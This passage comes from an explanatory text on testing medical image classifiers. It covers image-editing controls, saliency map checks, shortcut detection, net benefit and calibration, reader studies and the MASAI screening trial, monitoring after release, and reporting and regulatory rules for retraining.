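Editing an image to test a classifier can add something that no real photograph contains. If a developer covers a mole with a grey square and the classifier's answer changes, the cause may be the missing mole or the square itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites earlier evidence that filling a region with one fixed value can distort this kind of test. For vision transformers, which process an image in patches, it recommends making the network skip the hidden patches instead of painting over them.

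Jaheen used a control that works for any kind of network. He filled in each breast lesion and a 5-millimetre margin around it using the surrounding tissue, then measured how far the classifier's malignancy score fell. He did the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average effect, to separate the effect of losing the lesion from the effect of editing the image. By this measure, his classifiers relied less on the lesion in dense breasts. The difference persisted, though with less certainty, after he adjusted for the type of lesion and other features.

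The clinic could copy this control by painting skin over a patch with no ink each time it erases a mark. It can also ask dermatologists to pick out the edited photographs. Edits that fool dermatologists may still leave traces that a network can detect, so training a second network to tell edited images from real ones is a stronger check. If the second network succeeds, the classifier might be reacting to the same traces.

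An image generator has learned from medical images too, so when asked to add a pneumothorax, it might also add part of a chest drain. Physical changes avoid all of these problems where they are possible. One study, for example, photographed the same moles before and after someone drew on the skin.

### Attribution maps

Developers often present a heat map as evidence that a classifier uses the lesion. These heat maps, called attribution or saliency maps, colour each part of an image by its estimated influence on the answer. The simplest kind shows how much the diagnosis score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a very common method, works from the last network layer that keeps the image's spatial layout. This layer consists of many small grids, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the diagnosis score depends on it, adds the grids together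 and keeps the positive values. The resulting map is coarse; in Jaheen's mammograms, each cell covered about 6 millimetres.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. In the other they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its cases. A map that explains a diagnosis should change in both tests. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps after randomisation. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. On a mammogram, such a map could outline a tumour even if the network did not use the tumour in its diagnosis.

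Whether a saliency method passes the randomisation test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran four tests on eight methods, using chest X-rays. They tested whether the maps located the disease, whether they changed when the weights were randomised, and whether they stayed similar between two training runs and between two network designs. Every method failed at least one test. To score location, they treated each pixel as a small prediction and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

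| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' outlines, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row does not use the patient's X-ray, yet for pneumonia it beat seven of the eight methods. XRAI, which did best on location, failed the randomisation test on both diseases. Guided backpropagation passed it on both, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found that it failed. The two studies used different standards, since Arun and colleagues counted a map as changed once it differed from the original as much as the maps of two unrelated patients differ from each other.

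The location scores, however, assume that the network relies on visible signs of the disease. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains instead, an accurate map should highlight the drain and would score badly. A low score can therefore result from either a bad map or a bad classifier, and only the randomisation test partly distinguishes the two.

### A map on the lesion is weak evidence

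Developers can train a network to produce better-looking maps, which makes the maps less useful as evidence. Akter and colleagues compared an ordinary brain-tumour classifier with one trained to keep its Grad-CAM map aligned with the image when the image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of images for the new classifier, against 27.2% for the ordinary one. They then tested whether the highlighted areas affected the new classifier's answer more. When they restored the image from the hottest areas first, its probability for the diagnosis recovered faster (0.78 against 0.73, higher being better). When they removed the hottest areas first, the probability fell more slowly (0.41 against 0.36, lower being better). A third measure was 0.57 for both classifiers. The new maps matched the tumours more often, but the tests did not consistently show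 that the classifier depended more on the highlighted areas.

For pituitary tumours, the ordinary classifier was right about 95% of the time, but the hottest point on its map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of images. The classifier may have recognised the tumour type from the surrounding anatomy, or the map may be too coarse to pick out small targets. The map alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

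Jaheen's results show why a map needs to be read alongside a test that edits the image. Before any adjustment, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in others. Much of that difference arose because dense breasts had more calcifications. But hiding the lesion also had less effect in dense breasts, so some of the worse maps may have accurately reflected a classifier that relied less on the lesion.

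### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

Reviewers who look at maps one at a time can also miss shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that even when a classifier uses a shortcut consistently, the maps may not show it in every image. And a reviewer won't recognise a shortcut that people can't see.

OSCAR, a method Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, compares maps from three networks across a whole test set. The first network is the classifier being tested, the second was trained on balanced data to make the same diagnosis, and the third was trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by their importance to each network, and takes each region's median rank over all patients. If the classifier's ranking resembles the sex predictor's, the classifier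 may be using sex to make its diagnosis.

Some resemblance is innocent, because all three networks examine the chest. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced network can explain. If r₁ is the correlation between the rankings of the classifier and the sex predictor, and r₂ and r₃ are their correlations with the balanced network's ranking, the partial correlation is

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)).

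With r₂ and r₃ both at 0.5, an r₁ of 0.25 gives a partial correlation of zero, and an r₁ of 0.8 gives 0.73.

Achara and colleagues trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 X-rays in which nearly all patients with fluid were women and nearly all those without were men, with only 50 exceptions. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as they added exceptions. For Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, with a similar imbalance, the partial correlation was 0.89.

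These results are clear, but they come from extreme imbalances. OSCAR also requires that someone already suspect the attribute and have it on record for every patient. The images must line up so that a given region shows the same part of the body in everyone, so OSCAR can't test for a surgeon's ink, which can be anywhere around a mole. It also produces a correlation between maps, which is weaker evidence than a change in the classifier's answer. When Achara and colleagues used the maps to reduce the influence of the suspect regions, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and diagnosis rose from 26% to 30% for one design and fell slightly for the other.

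### Varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute

A simpler check would be to freeze the classifier and train a small predictor on its internal features. If that predictor can predict a patient's age, the network encodes age. But, as with the hospital signatures in pathology slides, that doesn't prove the network uses it. For example, rib cage size may help locate fluid and also indicate age.

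In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether a chest X-ray classifier uses the patient's age in its diagnosis. They added a second output that predicts age and shares most of the network with the diagnosis. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the shared part by a chosen number. A positive number makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it remove age. They trained five classifiers with each of 25 numbers, producing 125 classifiers that differed mainly in how well their features predicted age.

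For each classifier they measured how far its rates of true and false positives changed with age. If the network uses age as a shortcut, this performance gap should shrink as the encoding weakens. They tried it on the detection of fluid around the lungs with three versions of the training data:

| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between error in predicting age and performance gap |
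|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | +0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that classifiers that encoded less information about age had smaller gaps. The correlation was strong where Brown and colleagues had built in a bias and absent where they had removed it, as it should be. AUROC, the usual performance score, did not reveal the bias, averaging 0.901 with the biased data and 0.882 with the original.

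The experiment also shows that encoding alone is weak evidence that a classifier relies on an attribute. Brown and colleagues compared classifiers from the balanced and biased groups whose features predicted age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the balanced group and 47% in the biased group. Achara and colleagues found a similar result for sex with one network design, where a predictor using the classifier's features had an AUROC of 0.924 after biased training and 0.909 after balanced training. With the other design, the figures were 0.877 and 0.758, so biased training does sometimes strengthen encoding.

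Brown and colleagues also examined a skin classifier that was worse at recognising acne in older patients. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly, both of which suggest a shortcut. The correlation was −0.18 and not significant, and they concluded that something else probably caused the gap, such as acne looking different in older people. That may be right, but −0.18 is close to the −0.22 they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the acne result is better read as failing to detect a shortcut than as ruling one out. They acknowledge that the test shows whether an effect is present but does not measure its size.

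Shortcut testing needs many training runs, which are practical for a small Q-network but take a lot of compute for a vision-language model. Toolkits that examine only a network's features need less compute. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 such detectors on artificial data. Three flagged a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms. But the toolkit treats any information about sex or age that remains after accounting for the diagnosis as a sign of a shortcut. Many of its detectors therefore measure whether the network encodes sex or age rather than whether it relies on them, so an alarm from these detectors is a reason to run a test like that of Brown and colleagues.

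### Matching the test to the failure

| Failure | Test that can reveal it | When the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising patients from training | Split by patient | Duplicates under different names |
| A good score by luck | 95% confidence interval based on diseased patients | By chance, about one time in 20, or when a small subgroup has no interval of its own |
| A feature of one hospital's images | External validation | The new hospital shares the feature |
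| A known, visible cue such as ink | Results with and without it, then adding and removing it | Too few exceptions, or traces of editing |
| Diagnosis without the lesion | Hiding the lesion, with control edits | The classifier needs both lesion and cue |
| Poor results in an unlabelled subgroup | Review of errors, clustering | The group is very small, or the labels are wrong |
| Use of age or sex | Shortcut testing, OSCAR | Nobody recorded the attribute |
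| Answering from a question's wording | Swapping or removing the image | An unchanged answer happens to be correct |

### A shortcut nobody has thought of

Most of these tests depend on someone already suspecting a particular cue. For example, if the skin clinic photographs worrying lesions in a second room with a warmer lamp and nobody has noticed the difference, no one will tabulate results by lamp or edit the colour of the light.

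Hiding the lesion can work even when the developers don't know what the cue is. If the classifier continues to answer "melanoma" when every mole is hidden, it is using something in the rest of the picture. The developers can then hide more of the image, piece by piece, until the answer changes. They can also train a new network on photographs with the lesions removed. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) took a related approach, removing information from skin images in stages and measuring how well a network still performed. If a network trained without the lesions performs above chance, the background predicts the diagnosis. Some of that link may be legitimate, since sun-damaged skin is a real risk factor. The result doesn't prove that the original classifier used the background, but it gives the developers a reason to check how the clinic takes its photographs.

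But the lamp also colours the lesion, and a classifier that requires both warm light and a suspicious shape would pass the test in which lesions are hidden. Clustering the images by colour might separate the two rooms. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have on file, so clustering is worthwhile even when the records seem complete. Testing on images from a hospital with only one room would also expose the problem, if the developers happened to choose one.

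If every clinic that supplies images photographs worrying lesions in a better-lit room, the stored data may contain almost no exceptions that would help separate the effect of the lighting from that of the lesion itself. The developers then need new photographs, taken the same way for every patient before a doctor decides which lesions look dangerous.

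## Testing whether the classifier serves patients

The clinic can also use photographs of new patients to work out whether acting on the classifier's answers would do those patients more good than harm. Sensitivity and specificity aren't enough for this, because they don't account for how many needless excisions it is worth doing to find one more melanoma. The clinic's doctors gave their view of that when they chose the 20-to-1 reward table. They now need to know how well the classifier does by that standard on patients it did not learn from, and then whether doctors who use it make better decisions.

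### Net benefit and the reward table

The usual measure is net benefit. If the classifier sends TP melanomas and FP harmless lesions to surgery out of n lesions, and t is the decision threshold, then

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a needless excision divided by the benefit of finding a melanoma. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to an exchange rate because it converts needless procedures into the same unit as diseases found. At the clinic's threshold of 1/21, the factor is 1/20, so 20 needless excisions cancel out the benefit of finding one melanoma.

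Net benefit and the average reward are the same measure on different scales. The table gives −20 for a missed melanoma and −1 for a needless excision. Since 10% of the lesions are melanomas, the share of lesions that are missed melanomas is 0.1 − TP/n, and the average reward is

−20 × (0.1 − TP/n) − FP/n = 20 × (TP/n − FP/n × 1/20) − 2 = 20 × net benefit − 2.

The two measures therefore rank classifiers in the same order on any one set of patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* derives net benefit similarly, by dividing the total benefit of the decisions by the value of one true positive. At a different prevalence, the constant 2 becomes 20 times that prevalence.

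| Rule for excision | Melanomas excised per 1,000 lesions | Harmless lesions excised | Net benefit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-looking | 80 | 45 | 0.0778 | −0.445 |
| Every lesion | 100 | 900 | 0.0550 | −0.900 |
| Marked with ink, in a clinic without ink | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.000 |
| Marked with ink, in a clinic with ink | 90 | 45 | 0.0878 | −0.245 |

A net benefit of 0.0778 is equivalent to finding 78 melanomas per 1,000 lesions with no needless excisions. Compared with excising everything, the classifier that examines the lesion spares 855 harmless lesions but misses 20 melanomas. Those misses count as much as 400 needless excisions, so the gain is equivalent to avoiding 455 excisions without missing any melanomas. Vickers and colleagues recommend stating the result this way where current practice is to operate on everyone.

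Following the ink has the highest net benefit in the table in the clinic with ink, but the same net benefit as dismissing every lesion in the clinic without it. Like external validation, net benefit exposes a shortcut only where the shortcut fails, so a hospital should measure net benefit on its own patients, photographed as they will be in practice.

The formula also means that training on a harm-based reward table already optimizes net benefit at one threshold. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, propose net benefit as a training objective and expect it to produce more useful classifiers than an unweighted loss in some cases. They cite preliminary evidence and call for research into when this happens. The skin-cancer experiments of Barata and colleagues suggest that such cases may be few, since adjusting a supervised model's thresholds worked at least as well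 as reward training in two of their three scenarios.

### Trying other ratios

The doctors might have chosen the wrong ratio, or a patient might disagree with it. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the two strategies that need no classifier, which are to operate on everyone and to operate on no one. Operating on no one always has a net benefit of zero. These are some points from the skin clinic's curve:

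| Harm of a miss, in needless excisions | Threshold | Excise every lesion | Excise suspicious-looking lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2.0% | 0.0816 | 0.0791 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.0550 | 0.0778 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.0100 | 0.0755 |
| 4 | 20.0% | −0.1250 | 0.0688 |

If a classifier gives only an answer, its counts are the same at every threshold. It is worth using when the threshold lies between the share of melanomas among the lesions it dismisses (20 of 875, or 2.3%) and the share among those it flags (80 of 125, or 64%). Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is more than about 43 times as bad as a needless excision would do better to have every lesion removed. Vickers and colleagues consider a threshold below 2% or 3% plausible for skin biopsy, though hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis.

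A classifier that reports accurate probabilities is useful over a wider range, because the doctor can change its cut-off.

Clinicians and patients have to set the range of thresholds, and it can be wide. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries settled on thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing the more extensive operation. A 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as needless extensive surgery, while a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5 times as bad.

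Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance matters little here, because the rational choice is the option with the higher expected benefit, just as a commuter should take the bus route that has been faster on average. That is reasonable for a hospital that must choose between two classifiers today. But a hospital can usually keep its current practice and collect more cases, and it has good reason to do so when one classifier's lead depends on three or four melanomas. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals help decide whether more research is needed.

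Decision curves are also limited to questions where a predicted risk leads to a clearly specified action, such as a biopsy or a referral (*Agentic AI in medicine*, 2026). A vision-language model that writes a whole radiology report has no single threshold, so its developers need other evidence, such as expert review of the reports.

### Calibration at a new hospital

ADNEX also shows that a model's probabilities can be inaccurate for new patients. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues analysed its performance in 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.91, so the model still ranked patients well. But 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted, and its probabilities were too low across almost the whole range.

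Expected calibration error would not have shown whether the probabilities were too low or too high. The direction matters because, if a model's probabilities are too low, some patients who should have an operation fall below the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency of disease at each predicted probability. Two summary figures help in reading it. The ratio of observed to expected cases shows whether the probabilities are too low or too high overall, and the calibration slope shows whether they are too extreme (below 1) or not extreme enough (above 1). For ADNEX the slope was 0.93, so the spread of its probabilities was about right.

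ADNEX was still useful. At a threshold of 10%, it correctly flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and wrongly flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours. Its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 if everyone had extensive surgery. The difference is equivalent to about 13 fewer needless operations per 100 women.

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis from the model's log odds. This raised the probabilities without changing the ranking of patients, so more women crossed the threshold. Sensitivity improved and specificity fell, which is desirable when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy and F1 got noticeably worse. A hospital that chose between the two versions by accuracy, which is the same as the 1/0 reward, would have kept the badly calibrated one.

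A classifier with an excellent AUROC can still be harmful if it is poorly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every probability by 10, which does not affect the AUROC. In the skin clinic, a lesion with a 40% chance of being melanoma would then get a probability of 4%, and the doctor would dismiss it.

Recalibration needs a policy that outputs a range of probabilities. If a policy outputs only "excise" or "dismiss", the clinic can replace each label with the observed share of melanoma in that group, 64% and 2.3% respectively, but it can't separate the borderline lesions from the obvious ones.

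### When the disease is rarer

New hospitals often differ in how common the disease is. Suppose the skin clinic compares its two honest classifiers, one with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the other with 80% and 95%:

| Classifier | Net benefit, 10% melanoma | Net benefit, 1% melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 80% | 0.0810 | −0.0009 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 0.0778 | 0.0055 |
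| Excise every lesion | 0.0550 | −0.0395 |

At the first clinic, the more sensitive classifier is slightly better. At a clinic where only 1% of lesions are melanomas, both classifiers recognise melanoma as well as before, but using the more sensitive one is worse than dismissing every lesion. It leads doctors to remove 22 harmless lesions for each melanoma it finds, and they will accept only 20.

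In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of prevalence shifts on 30 medical image-classification tasks. They trained a network for each task, then tested it on a balanced set and on sets where one condition was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew. Decision thresholds tuned on the balanced set were no longer the best ones, and F1 scores on the balanced and imbalanced sets differed by as much as 0.46.

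Temperature scaling did not solve the problem because it cannot shift probabilities towards the conditions that have become more common. Godau and colleagues added a separate constant for each condition and weighted the calibration cases to match the expected prevalence at the new hospital. This kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced wrong answers by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. The method needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, for example from medical records, and no labelled images from the new hospital.

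The method assumes that a melanoma looks the same at both hospitals and only the number of melanomas differs. Godau and colleagues made sure of this by drawing both sets from the same collection. A hospital with 1% melanomas may well see them earlier, when they are harder to recognise, so Godau and colleagues still call for a test on real data from the new site. Recalibration is the first step, but only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets mentioned it.

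### Putting doctors into the test

Everything so far assumes that the clinic follows the classifier's recommendations. In practice, a doctor decides, and may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one.

A reader study tests this by having several doctors diagnose the same stored images with and without the classifier, then comparing the results. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* used this design with Transpara, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas on breast images. The radiologists who selected the cases and checked the reference labels did not take part as readers, so no reader already knew the cases. Reader studies are fairly quick and can include plenty of cancers. However, doctors may behave differently than they would in a busy clinic when, as in the skin-cancer study by Barata and colleagues, they know that no patient depends on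 their answers and they see melanomas more often than usual.

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on every new patient, but the doctors treating them don't see its answers. This shows whether it works on the cases and images the clinic receives, including blurred photographs, unusual skin conditions and files in the wrong format, without putting anyone at risk. It can't show how doctors would respond to the answers. Verification bias is a problem here too, so before the trial starts, the clinic needs a plan for following up patients whom only the classifier flagged. By then it also needs a rule for when to tell a doctor about a strong warning.

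*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening of 15,356 German women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the result from the AI software, Transpara. Any case that the software gave its highest risk score then went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had passed it.

| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and Transpara |
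|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed in the consensus meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The program found ten additional cancers and led to 139 additional recalls of women without cancer. By the net-benefit formula, this is an improvement if the lowest cancer risk that justifies a recall is below 10/149, or 6.7%. This calculation leaves out the work of discussing 861 more cases. All nine invasive cancers that only the program found were of a type that usually grows slowly, so some might never have caused harm. The program also gave less than the top score to 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

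The study lists a sensitivity of 100% for the two radiologists and the program together, but only because Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if none of the three had flagged her.

### The MASAI trial

To learn whether patients fare better with a classifier, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't. Random assignment makes the two groups similar. The largest example in this field is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's final results.

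The trial assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, two read those with a high score, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that screening missed and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible.

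| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that standard. The trial did not establish that AI lowers the rate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 82 missed cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the difference of 16 in the more aggressive types is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

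The sensitivity result is statistically significant but harder to interpret. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If those 1.4 extra cancers would all otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much, but they fell by 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been diagnosed later or not at all. Earlier detection and overdiagnosis both raise measured sensitivity, and longer follow-up would help distinguish them.

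The benefit to the health service is clearer. Lund University reports that radiologists had 44% less reading, and that several Swedish regions have started to introduce the system. Equally good results with much less work would be enough to justify the system in a screening programme that is short of radiologists.

Nothing published about Transpara's training mentions a reward. Lehnen and colleagues describe a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image classifier, trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy and some that radiologists had earlier missed. That sounds like ordinary supervised learning, though the details are proprietary. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the company sets Transpara's scale so that roughly 10% of examinations receive each score from 1 to 10, which means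 the score is not a probability. In the German study, 8.3% of the women with a score of 10 had cancer.

None of the reinforcement-learning studies discussed in earlier sections was a prospective trial with patients. Such trials may exist elsewhere, but their absence here is consistent with Basile and colleagues' view that the field was at an early stage. Work on language models has also relied on written cases. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, for example, compared the diagnoses and reasoning of the two models, and DeepSeek R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. MASAI's results can't replace a prospective trial of a reinforcement-learning classifier, since they apply to one version of one program used in one workflow.

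### Monitoring after release

A classifier that passed a trial may fail later if the clinic buys a new camera, a different group of patients starts to attend, or surgeons start marking the skin earlier or later. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes that even the season can change how common a disease is.

The clinic can rarely keep calculating sensitivity, because it may not hear about a dismissed melanoma for years. It can instead track the share of removed lesions that turn out to be melanomas and have a dermatologist re-examine a random sample of the dismissed lesions.

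The clinic can track the share of lesions that the classifier flags every day, without labels. If surgeons stopped marking lesions before the photograph, a classifier that relies only on the ink would go from flagging 13.5% of lesions to flagging none, and someone would notice within a day. A classifier that flags lesions with either ink or a suspicious appearance would go from 18.6% to 12.5%. With 1,000 lesions before the change and 1,000 after it, that drop is almost four times its standard error, so the clinic would probably detect it. The clinic would still have to find the cause, because fewer melanomas among the patients would also lower the share. The check also misses any change that leaves the share the same, such as one that adds as many false alarms as it removes correct flags.

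Monitoring also gets harder as doctors rely more on the classifier. If they biopsy mainly what it flags, the new labels will mostly agree with its predictions, and a developer who retrains on them will reinforce its tendency to miss the same kinds of cases. The best protection is to regularly get second opinions on a small number of randomly chosen cases, though this requires funding.

### What researchers have to report

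Journals use checklists to make studies of medical AI easier to judge. Four of them cover the stages from stored data to a trial:

| Checklist | Kind of study |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome |
| STARD-AI | Measuring diagnostic accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI | First use with real patients, on a small scale |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials |

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 main items for researchers to report. Researchers should state where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they chose any thresholds, and how the test patients differ from the training patients. They should also explain which performance measures they used, such as calibration and clinical utility. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial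 intelligence*, added or changed 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests after consulting more than 240 people. One of the resulting 40 items is whether the disease is as common in the data as among the intended patients.

Neither checklist has a specific item for the reward, the verifier or a test for shortcuts. A conscientious researcher could still report them under other items. For example, TRIPOD+AI requires "all model building steps" and a rationale for any thresholds, and a reward table is a building step that implies a threshold. But a team could describe its network and data, name its algorithm, omit that the reward penalized a missed cancer 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, and reasonably believe it had complied.

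The STARD-AI item closest to a shortcut test covers error analysis, bias and fairness, and it applies only "if undertaken". In a completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* that accompanies a diagnostic study based on sound recordings, the entries for this item, the planned sample size and adverse events are blank.

The other two checklists focus on how people use the system. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, DECIDE-AI covers safety and human factors in early clinical use, and CONSORT-AI covers human-AI interaction, the skills users need, and error analysis. Error analysis might reveal a shortcut if someone looks for a pattern in the errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* points out that a completed checklist does not certify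 that a system is useful.

### Retraining after approval

Changing a reward table means retraining the classifier. The new version may classify any lesion differently, so the evidence for the old version no longer fully applies.

In the United States, the maker of an authorised device normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan in advance. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe each change, explain how the maker will develop and validate it, and assess its risks.

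Such a plan suits retraining on new photographs with the same reward table, since the developer can promise that sensitivity and specificity will not fall. A new reward table is harder to plan for because its purpose is to trade one for the other. The developer would have to state beforehand how much each may change and who may request the new table.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation before release and continued data collection afterwards. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the evidence, and the maker generally has to involve it again before a substantial change. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the maker fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment,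 which is similar to the American provision. The European Commission has since proposed changing how the act applies to medical devices, so the current text may differ.

Haimerl and Reich (2025) developed measures that weight a medical classifier's errors by the risk they carry, and argue that this approach fits the EU's requirements. Net benefit also weights errors by their harm, for decisions with two options. A developer could therefore use the same ratio of harms in the reward table, the test on new patients and the risk analysis for the regulator.

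Changing only the threshold avoids retraining, but it still changes the balance between missed melanomas and needless excisions, so it may need authorisation too. The evidence is much easier to produce, because the developer can apply the new threshold to the probabilities saved from the last validation study and count the melanomas and harmless lesions whose classification changes.
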